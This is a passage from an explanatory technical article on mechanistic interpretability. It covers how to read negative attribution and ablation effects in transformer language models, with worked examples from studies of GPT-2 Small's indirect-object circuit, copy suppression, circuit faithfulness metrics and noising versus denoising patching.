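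The head therefore favours "bottom" whatever the prompt contains. A constant bias that no later head removes could produce the same result, so the evidence for erasure is the projection ratio. The study covers one head in one small model, with answer tokens chosen to match that head's output. It shows that erasure can distort attribution scores, but does not establish that this is common.

### How much of the output cancels

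Oskin measured opposing contributions in 18 models, six trained for the study and 12 existing ones with up to seven billion parameters. A component here is either a neuron or a single channel of an attention head, each of which multiplies a number by a write vector. The negative contributions to the predicted token had a median total size of seven times the net contribution, which is the positive total minus the size of the negative total. At that ratio, a net contribution of 10 comes from positive contributions totaling 80 and negative contributions totaling 70 in size.

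With this much cancellation, the number of components behind a prediction depends on how one treats the sign. Oskin counted how many it takes to reach 90% of three different totals. For the study's main model, which has 46,080 components and the GPT-2 Small architecture, the medians over 115 predictions were:

| Total to reach 90% of | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Net | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
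| Absolute values of all contributions | 23,971 |

In the 12 existing models, the count ranged from 31 to 330 against the net, and from about 3,300 to 210,000 by absolute value.

The count measured against the net is low partly because of arithmetic. In the example with 80 up and 70 down, the net is 10, so the few largest positive contributions that add up to 9 are enough to reach 90% of it. Counting this way assumes that the remaining 71 up and 70 down cancel each other, but the sum doesn't determine which contributions cancel which.

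Oskin therefore also removed components and reran the model. Removing the 128 highest-ranked components changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5%. Removing the 16 highest-ranked components lowered the answer's logit by 5.1 times the average change in other logits when the ranking used signed scores, and by 2.9 times when it used absolute values. The absolute ranking does worse because it includes components with large negative scores, and removing those can raise the answer's logit.

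The sign therefore helps predict the effect of removal, but the size is less reliable. The answer's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions. Oskin attributes this shortfall to the remaining components computing something different.

### Are the opposing contributions housekeeping?

Oskin interprets most of the cancelling contributions as housekeeping, which means moving information between layers and keeping the stream organized so that many concepts can share it. If this interpretation is right, most negative scores have little to do with the answer.

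One test used 100 pairs of text positions in each of six models. The two positions in a pair share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, so each prediction is a plausible loser at the other position, meaning a token the model might have predicted but didn't. The test found no sign that the models suppress the loser specifically. The ratio of negative to positive contributions was 0.86 to 0.96 for the loser and 0.87 to 0.97 for another token from the model's top fifty, whereas specific suppression should have made the loser's ratio higher. Removing the eight components that most opposed each token raised the two tokens' logits by similar amounts.

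This is good evidence that suppressing particular tokens doesn't account for most of the negative total, but it doesn't show that the rest is housekeeping. A median over pairs could also miss a few specialized components.

Oskin's other evidence is less direct. In the main model, a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for 74% of what a layer adds, which suggests that much of what the layer does is the same whatever the model is about to predict. But that figure covers positive and negative writes together. Oskin also notes that the prediction lies within the directions the map acts on, so the map can't separate housekeeping from work on the answer.

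Another experiment tested whether the remaining components store information for later tokens. At one position, Oskin removed everything except the components counted against the net, and compared this with keeping a random set of the same size. Both removals harmed predictions of later tokens about equally. However, both took out almost the entire model at that position, so the harm would be similar whether or not the removed components stored anything. Better evidence is that the loss on the next 16 tokens rose only slightly, by less than 0.1 from a typical value of about 3.2, although those tokens could still draw on every other position.

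Many contributions are also nearly constant. When Oskin split each component's activation into its average and its deviation from that average, the average accounted for about three quarters of the positive and negative totals in the main model, half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. In another training run of the main model, four attention channels wrote almost the same large vectors at every position. The net contribution was negative on 39% of the pairs, although the predictions were as confident as in other runs. When Oskin changed the reference value from zero to the average by subtracting each component's average write, that share fell to 3%. The sign therefore depended on the reference value, as it does with Integrated Gradients.

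Some negative contributions help the model do its task. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attention layers in the middle of these models promote concepts that fit the negated phrase, such as "mammal", and to a lesser extent suppress the negated concept. A negative score for an amphibian here reflects suppression that helps the model reach the right answer.

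Later attention layers instead promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog", which counts against the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues restricted these layers to attending to the first and current tokens, so they could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. The researchers tried starting the restriction at different layers, and these are the best results, so they may somewhat overstate the improvement.

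Both studies can be right, because Oskin's pairs come from ordinary text, where a few components that matter mainly for negation would hardly affect the median.

### Tests for a negative score

Comparing scores on matched prompts can separate constant contributions from those that depend on the task. *Every Component Is a Lookup* does this in GPT-2 Small. Its test prompts, like the one about John and Mary, require the model to give the name that appears only once, and its control prompts remove that task. The paper traces credit back from heads known to take part in the task and records how often each earlier component appears among their sources.

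In the third to seventh layers, components that earlier patching experiments had linked to the task appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. The frequency of first-layer components hardly changed, so the paper compares them to a bias term. The control prompts separate task components from other components less clearly in the eighth and ninth layers, where task components appeared only about 15 points less often. Components with no known role in the task appeared up to 19 points less often.

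The table lists the main readings of a negative score and a test for each.

| Possible reading | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The input is only below a high baseline | Recompute the score against zero, the dataset mean and a matched prompt | The sign changes |
| The output is past its peak, but the input still raised it overall | Set the input to its baseline and rerun the model | The output falls |
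| The component promotes the answer, but promotes the wrong answer more | Score the two logits separately | Both scores are positive |
| The component writes the same thing on every prompt | Replace its input with unrelated text | The score hardly changes |
| The component is erasing an earlier write | Subtract the earlier component's output from its input | The score moves close to zero |
| The component responds to evidence against the answer | Change only that evidence in the prompt | The score moves to zero or above |

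More than one reading can be true at once. Some attention heads suppress a token because earlier components have already promoted it, so they would pass the test for erasure while also responding to the prompt. To distinguish this from the erasure in GELU-4L, a researcher has to run the unrelated-text test on the earlier component too. The later head is removing a constant if the earlier component's output stays the same, but may be weakening a real prediction if that output changes with the prompt.

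Removing a component can raise all the logits, so tests that do this should measure the answer's logit minus its strongest competitor's, rather than the answer's logit alone. Oskin found that in GPT-2 the sign of the effect typically differed between the two measures in 39% of cases.

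## If removing a component raises the score, was it working against the answer?

Sometimes it was, but a rise in the score doesn't prove it. The value that replaced the activation may have favoured the answer, or the score may have risen on one metric and fallen on another. A component that lowers the right answer's score on the test prompts may still improve the model's predictions on most other text.

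We can write the result of an ablation as

ablation effect = clean metric − ablated metric

where the clean metric comes from the ordinary run and the ablated metric from the run with the activation replaced. If the metric is the logit difference, a positive effect suggests that the component supported the right answer, because the score fell without it. A negative effect suggests that the component opposed the right answer. The signs swap for a metric such as the loss, where lower is better.

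### The replacement value

An ablation measures the effect of an activation relative to whatever replaces it. Suppose a component's activation is 4 on some prompt, its mean over a dataset is 5, and the output rises one for one with the activation.

- Zero ablation moves the activation from 4 to 0, so the output falls by 4 and the effect is 4.
- Mean ablation moves the activation from 4 to 5, so the output rises by 1 and the effect is −1.

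As with attribution scores computed from different baselines, both results are correct, because the component supports the answer but less than usual. Someone who ran only the mean ablation might wrongly conclude that the component suppresses the answer.

Resample ablation uses the activation from another, randomly chosen input and averages the result over many draws. If the output is proportional to the activation, this average agrees with mean ablation, but otherwise the two can differ in sign. For example, suppose the output equals the activation up to 5 and stays at 5 above that, and the dataset values 1, 5 and 9 are equally common. The mean is still 5, so mean ablation raises the output from 4 to 5. Resampling gives outputs of 1, 5 and 5, which average 3.67, so it lowers the output by 0.33.

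The mean also depends on which inputs go into it. The prompt about John and Mary is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small does this. Zero ablation gave them noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant, so they used mean ablation instead.

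Wang and colleagues took the mean over prompts with three different names, because a mean over IOI prompts would have kept everything those prompts share, including the repetition of one name, which helps solve the task. They averaged only within the same sentence template so that the replacement kept the grammatical role of each position.

### Lost information and false information

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can harm a model. The first, deletion, removes the information the activation carried about the input. The second, spoofing, adds false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

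Spoofing can also make a harmless component look harmful. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes this risk for IOI. If the replacement activation comes from a prompt with another name, it can insert that name as a competitor to the wrong answer. The score then improves because of what the researcher inserted, even if the original activation did no harm. Dahiya and Blondin reduce the risk by averaging over many pairs of names in both orders, so that the replacement isn't tied to any one name.

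Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that changes the model's predictions least. It starts from the mean and uses gradient descent to minimize a loss that compares the ablated model's predictions with the full model's. Because the constant is the same for every input, it deletes as much information about the input as zero, mean or resample ablation does. Any additional damage from those methods must therefore come from spoofing.

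Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The table also shows each method's rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on the same prompt with different, randomly chosen names. They consider counterfactual ablation possibly the best of the earlier measures when a good matching prompt exists.

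| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from spoofing. A large effect under either method is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the information in that component.

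However, optimal ablation doesn't show the direction of an effect. Its loss measures how far predictions move from the full model's, so any change raises the loss, even one that makes the right answer more likely. Finding the direction still requires measuring something like the logit difference while the optimal constant replaces the component's output.

Random noise can reverse a sign too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied this with head 0.10 of GPT-2 Small (layer 0, head 10, both counted from zero), which helps with IOI by detecting that a name is repeated. They corrupted the second "John" in two ways, by swapping it for "Mary" and by adding noise to its embedding, and then patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run.

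Head 0.10 appeared to harm performance when the prompts were corrupted with noise, but not when the name was swapped. On the noisy prompts, the head largely lost its usual attention to the earlier mention of the name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any it was trained on, though they call their evidence tentative.

### The choice of metric

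Even with a fixed replacement, the same ablation can raise one metric and lower another. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of only three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits of 3, 1 and 3, where "Mary" is correct. Removing a component changes the logits to 5, 4 and 3. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls from 2 to 1, but the probability of "Mary" rises from about 0.47 to 0.67.

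| Metric | Clean | Ablated | What the change suggests about the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 3 | 5 | It opposes "Mary" |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 2 | 1 | It supports "Mary" over "John" |
| Probability of "Mary" | 47% | 67% | It opposes "Mary" |
| Loss | 0.76 | 0.41 | It makes the prediction worse |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 0 | 0.52 | It matters, in an unknown direction |

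The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. KL divergence measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the clean ones. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so it can't distinguish a helpful component from a harmful one.

The component in the example lowers the logits of both names, "John" by 3 and "Mary" by 2. It makes a name less likely to come next, but it also helps the model choose between the names. Seeing both effects requires the two logits together, because no single row of the table shows both.

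If the ablation had raised both names' logits by the same amount, the logit difference wouldn't have changed. Components that only make the next word more likely to be a name therefore don't affect the metric, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between two names but a drawback when those components matter.

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found such a case in a transformer they trained to solve Sudoku, where each token places one digit in one cell. The last MLP layer contains 91 neurons that each activate when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. The write vector of such a neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell almost equally, by 3.00 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the digits. Before this layer, the right digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.77%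 of cases.

These neurons would therefore seem to have almost no effect if measured by the logit difference between the right digit and a wrong one in the same cell. But Kniazev and Fijalkow tested boards with two cells ready to fill, and ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The right placement's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 59 percentage points, and the model switched to the other cell. A logit difference between placements in the two cells would have shown this effect.

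Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can also raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model. A model running on a corrupted prompt usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. The damage moves its predictions closer to uniform, which lowers that probability and raises the logit difference.

To guard against this, Dahiya and Blondin add a third name that doesn't appear in the prompt:

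three-name margin = logit of the right name − the higher of the logits of the repeated name and the unrelated name

The margin rises only if the right name gains on its strongest competitor. Ablating heads suspected of promoting the wrong name in four partly trained models raised the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one in all four, and each 95% interval was above zero. The margin also rose in all four, but its interval was above zero in only two. The heads clearly hurt the right name relative to the repeated one, but the evidence that they hurt it relative to other names is weaker.

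Probability has the opposite problem and can miss suppressive components altogether. In a choice between two tokens, a logit difference of −4 gives the right answer a probability of 1.8%. Patching in a head that lowers the difference by another 1 reduces that to 0.7%, a change of about one percentage point, while a head that raises the difference by 4 takes the probability to 50%. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiment with swapped names, probability identified only one of two known suppressive heads, whereas logit difference and KL divergence identified both. (Their KL score does have a sign, because it measures whether a patch brings a corrupted run closer to the clean output.)

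### Heads that write against the right name

Those two suppressive heads come from Wang and colleagues' study of IOI. GPT-2 Small is good at the task. It prefers the right name to the repeated one on 99.3% of prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues attribute most of this performance to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that together carry out a task. It contains 26 attention heads with several roles, described here for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

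- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.
- Negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

To find the heads that act directly on the output, the researchers replaced each head's activation with its activation on a prompt with three random names, and measured the direct effect. Replacing the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, sharply lowered the logit difference. Replacing the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, raised it.

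An analysis of the weights supports this result. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they repeated the test on the negative name movers with the sign of the output reversed, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The output of the negative name movers therefore lowers the logit of whichever name they attend to.

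The simple reading of a negative ablation effect is right for heads 10.7 and 11.10 on this task, where they do lower the correct answer's score. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge, which would avoid a very high loss when its preferred name is wrong.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested what head 10.7, which they call L10H7, does on ordinary text. They found that it mainly suppresses words that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. For the phrase "All's fair in love and", the mechanism has three steps:

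1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", copying it from the phrase.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction in the residual stream at "and", and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", attention head L10H7 lowers the logit of a repeated "Adobe" and so helps the correct word, "passwords". In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the same steps lower the logit of the correct answer, "Mary". The name mover heads promote "Mary", which appears earlier in the prompt, and L10H7 then attends to that word and suppresses it.

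Lowering the probability of correct answers can still reduce the average loss, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In a hypothetical example, the earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 90%, but the word is correct only 70% of the time. A suppressing head reduces the average loss by lowering the word's probability to 70% and raising that of the only alternative to 30%.

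| | Loss when the repeated word is correct | Loss when the alternative is correct | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the head | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| With the head | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |

The head makes the prediction worse in 70% of cases but still improves the average. On a test set made up only of those cases, removing the head would improve every prediction. IOI is such a test set, because the name that the name movers copy is almost always correct.

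McDougall and colleagues support the mechanism with evidence from the model's weights and behaviour. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how L10H7 would change the logits if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. In a similar calculation for step 2, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token drew the most attention to that same token. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

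They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The KL divergence from the full model was 76.9% smaller than when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its mean, so copy suppression accounts for about that share of what the head does. They averaged over a large sample of web text similar to GPT-2's training data, so this evidence is much broader than IOI.

Over that same text, L10H7 reduces the loss, mostly through its direct effect on the output. "Working against the answer" therefore describes what the head does on IOI, but not its role in general. The effect of ablating L10H7 also depends on what the earlier layers have predicted, since the head has little to suppress if they haven't copied anything. The study leaves open how strongly the head suppresses copying in a given context and why training produces such heads.

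### Suppressing the wrong answer

Suppression helps directly when it lowers the logit of a wrong answer. In the Sudoku model, Kniazev and Fijalkow found attention heads that each cover particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the logits of digits already present there. Replacing one of these heads with its mean output raised the logits of illegal placements in the area it covers by 0.94 to 1.69 and slightly lowered them elsewhere, so removing the head makes errors more likely. Whether an ablation that raises a logit helps or hurts performance depends on whether that logit belongs to a right or wrong answer.

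Dahiya and Blondin traced a similar head through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, these models temporarily prefer the wrong name in IOI. In the 160-million-parameter model, this preference was strongest at step 2,000 of 143,000, when the model preferred the right name on only 32% of prompts and the mean logit difference was −0.75. The loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period.

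At that point, a set of attention heads was copying the repeated name. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with its average over prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.80. To check that the heads copy names, they changed only the information the heads read at the first mention of "John", substituting another name. The heads then promoted that name.

The head that suppresses the repeated name most strongly at the end of training was barely involved at step 2,000:

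| Checkpoint | Attention to the second "John" | Direct contribution to the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 85% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93% | −6.22 |

In the fully trained model, ablating this head lowered the logit difference by 2.66. Unlike L10H7, it lowers the wrong name's logit, so its suppression supports the right answer. Dahiya and Blondin also copied the head's final parameters into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else, which raised the mean logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85. In the three model sizes they studied most closely, such transplants closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the fully trained model.

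The effect of an intervention can reverse over training. Replacing the middle-layer residual stream at the second "John" with a random vector of the same length raised the logit difference by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. Using the stream's value from a prompt with a different name in that position gave almost the same results, so the reversal comes from disrupting the original information, not from what the replacement adds. That information first contributed to a harmful preference and later helped the model avoid the repeated name.

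Copying also came before suppression in two separately trained GPT-2 models. The detailed evidence about individual heads comes only from Pythia models with up to one billion parameters. The study doesn't establish why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data.

### Late layers and a correct count

Suppression in the last layers may also explain some errors. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models to count how often a letter occurs in a word. Most models were right about one time in three, which is chance level for counts of 1, 2 and 3. But simple classifiers trained on the residual stream at the end of the word recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model's final answer was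 wrong.

To find where the answer goes wrong, the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They then measured a gap:

gap = probability of the model's eventual answer − probability of the correct count

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by about 9, and the last layer's MLP by about 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for almost the whole effect, about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that a few late components override a correct count. They found the same pattern in models with seven to nine billion parameters and in models trained to follow instructions.

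The gap by itself is weak evidence for suppression, because it widens when the correct count becomes less likely but also when only the wrong answer becomes more likely. The researchers measured it only on prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to overtake the correct one at some point in the model. Qwen2.5-3B also answers "1" almost every time, so a late MLP that always promotes "1" would look suppressive when the correct count is 2 or 3 but helpful when it is 1.

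Some of the information may also never reach the last layers in usable form. The classifiers were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, and their accuracy there was consistently below 80%. The patching results offer some causal support for suppression. For one late attention head in Qwen, restoring its output from a clean prompt lowered the logit difference by 10% to 15% of the distance between the clean and corrupted runs. A more direct test would ablate the last MLP on words with every count and record the logits of "1", "2" and "3" separately. If the MLP suppresses correct counts, ablating it should raise the logit of the correct count, whichever number that is.

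### Circuits that score above 100%

Suppressive components also complicate the evaluation of circuits. Researchers usually keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and check how much of the model's performance remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, define this share as the faithfulness f of a circuit:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

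Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model.

Suppose a model's supportive components together add 12 to the logit difference, its suppressive components subtract 6, and the empty circuit scores 0. The full model then scores 6.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
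|---|---|---|---|
| No components | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Supportive components worth 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| All supportive components | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| All components | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit with every supportive component scores 200% because it leaves out the components that normally suppress the answer. The circuit that scores 6 is more misleading because it matches the full model's score. It seems to explain the model perfectly, although it lacks half of the support and all of the suppression. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

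Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used faithfulness for two goals, and split it into two metrics. For both, they measure the faithfulness of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections between components, and plot it against size.

- The **integrated circuit performance ratio**, or CPR, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards methods that find components with positive effects, even if faithfulness goes above 1.
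- The **integrated circuit-model distance**, or CMD, is the area between the curve and the line at 1. Zero is best, so it penalizes a circuit that does better than the full model as well as one that does worse.

In the example, a circuit with a faithfulness of 2 improves CPR but is as bad for CMD as the empty circuit. The choice of metric therefore affects which methods look best. One benchmarked method learns which connections it can ablate without changing the model's behaviour, which favours keeping suppressive connections. It was competitive with the best methods on CMD but did less well on CPR, as Mueller and colleagues expected. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits.

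CMD can still miss a circuit's lack of suppressive components. The circuit that scores 6 in the table has a distance of zero at its own size. If larger circuits add the remaining supportive and suppressive components in balance, faithfulness stays close to 1 and CMD stays low despite the omission. KL divergence can help because it compares the model's whole output and doesn't reward a circuit for exceeding the original score. But as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it also responds to changes unrelated to the task.

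The choice between the metrics also determines how to rank components when building a circuit. If the aim is to find what promotes a behaviour, it makes sense to rank components by signed effect and evaluate the circuit with CPR. If the aim is to reproduce the model's whole computation, researchers should rank by absolute effect and use CMD. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, only the absolute ranking would place L10H7 near the top.

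## Why do the two directions of patching disagree?

The two directions of activation patching are noising, which changes a component while the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, and denoising, which changes it while the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. If the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, the two results differ and can have opposite signs.

### Noising and denoising step by step

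We can reuse the two landmark prompts from earlier, with "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one.

- **Noising** runs the clean prompt, but gives one component its activation from the Louvre prompt. If "Rome" loses its lead over "Paris", the component's clean activation was necessary for the right answer.
- **Denoising** runs the corrupted prompt, but gives the component its activation from the Colosseum prompt. If "Rome" overtakes "Paris", the clean activation was sufficient to restore the answer.

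Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. They illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion, but only denoising the neuron restores it. Denoising the head brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace". The neuron's saved activation comes from a run that contained both words, so it already includes the results of the earlier steps. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that the relevant information passes through a component, but not that the component computed it.

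### AND and OR gates

The "Prize" neuron behaves like an AND gate, because it needs both inputs. An OR gate needs only one. Suppose component C combines the signals of A and B, both of which are present on the clean prompt and absent on the corrupted one:

| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | Breaks the behaviour | No effect, because B is still present |
| Denoising A alone | No effect, because B is still absent | Restores the behaviour |

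Noising therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. In a transformer, a head that depends on an earlier head resembles an AND gate, and two heads that can each do the same job resemble an OR gate.

Ordinary nonlinear functions can produce OR gates. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which is 0 if x and y are both 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The three circuit-finding methods in that paper failed to identify both inputs of such a gate in a one-layer toy transformer.

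*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, whose inputs have separate effects that add up. Most methods rely on noising, which finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, so they return incomplete circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes patching in both directions to tell the gates apart. An input that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate.

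### The interaction term

Real components are rarely just on or off. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe the disagreement for any output value. They write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted prompt and M for the component, whose activations on the two prompts are M(a) and M(a′). Y is the metric, which takes four values:

- Y(a) in the clean run
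- Y(a′) in the corrupted run
- Y(a, M(a′)) in the noised run, which has the clean prompt and the corrupted activation
- Y(a′, M(a)) in the denoised run, which has the corrupted prompt and the clean activation

The two effects are then:

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

In both directions of patching, the effect is the metric with the clean activation minus the metric with the corrupted one. A positive effect therefore means that the clean activation raises the metric relative to the corrupted one.

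The paper calls the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, or PIE. The noising effect equals the PIE plus an interaction term, INT:

noising effect = PIE + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. A transformer always has a path around the component, because the residual stream carries information past every component to the later layers.

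In the following cases, the component and the rest of the network each send a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two signals is 1.

| Gate | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | PIE | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
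| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With exclusive-or, a component's clean activation raises the output in one direction of patching and lowers it in the other, because its effect depends on the signals from the rest of the network. Denoising turns on the component's signal when no other signal is on, which raises the output from 0 to 1. Noising turns off the component's signal while a second signal stays on. This also raises the output from 0 to 1, so the clean activation must have been keeping it at 0.

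Neither denoising nor noising is closer to the component's real effect. The denoising effect is called "pure" only because of which input we labeled "clean" and which "corrupted". If we swap the labels, the old noising effect becomes the pure one, with its sign reversed, and INT stays the same.

### When the two directions agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth network, the interaction depends on three things:

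INT = δ_M · H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the metric, which measures how curved the later computation is. If the curvature stays the same, halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

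To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by each effect and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names are swapped | 0.919 |
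| Greater-Than, which asks for a year later than a given one | The last two digits of the given year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names replace all the names | 0.509 |

In larger models, the agreement between the two directions can be close to zero. It was 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. A list of the most important heads in those models depends mainly on which direction the researcher chose.

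Using similar prompts reduces the disagreement but can also hide part of the mechanism. Induction heads help GPT-2 Small detect the repeated name in IOI. When the two prompts use unrelated names, noising ranks induction head 5.5 second among all 144 heads. When the names are swapped instead, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranks in the top 26, because both prompts contain a repeated name and the computation that detects it changes little.

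Artificial test models can also make the problem look smaller than it is. A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, giving researchers models with known circuits for testing their methods. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions, so the effects of different components mostly add. A method that works on these models may still fail on a trained one.

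### Opposite signs in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured both effects for each head in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names in the corrupted version. Some of the mean effects on the logit difference were:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (PIE) | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
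| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 resembles an input to an OR gate. Its clean output promotes "Mary", and inserting that output into a prompt that doesn't mention her raises the logit difference by about 2.6. Removing the same output from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.3, because the head matters much less when the rest of the circuit also runs on the clean prompt.

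Head 8.6 resembles an input to an AND gate. It steers the name movers away from "John", which is useful only if the prompt contains "Mary" for them to copy instead. The corrupted prompt contains neither name, so steering the name movers there hardly affects the comparison between "Mary" and "John".

Patching head 9.6 has effects of opposite sign in the two directions. Wang and colleagues found that replacing this head's output lowered the logit difference, but they measured only the direct effect. The figures here also include the changes that the replacement causes in later heads, which are large enough to reverse the result in the clean run. Six of the circuit's 26 heads have mean effects of opposite sign, but head 9.6 is the only one where both effects are larger than 0.2 in magnitude.

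The evidence is clearer for head 10.7, which lowers the score of the right name in both directions of patching. But for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the size of its mean, so the effect on a single prompt can easily have the opposite sign from the average.

### Why neither ranking is enough

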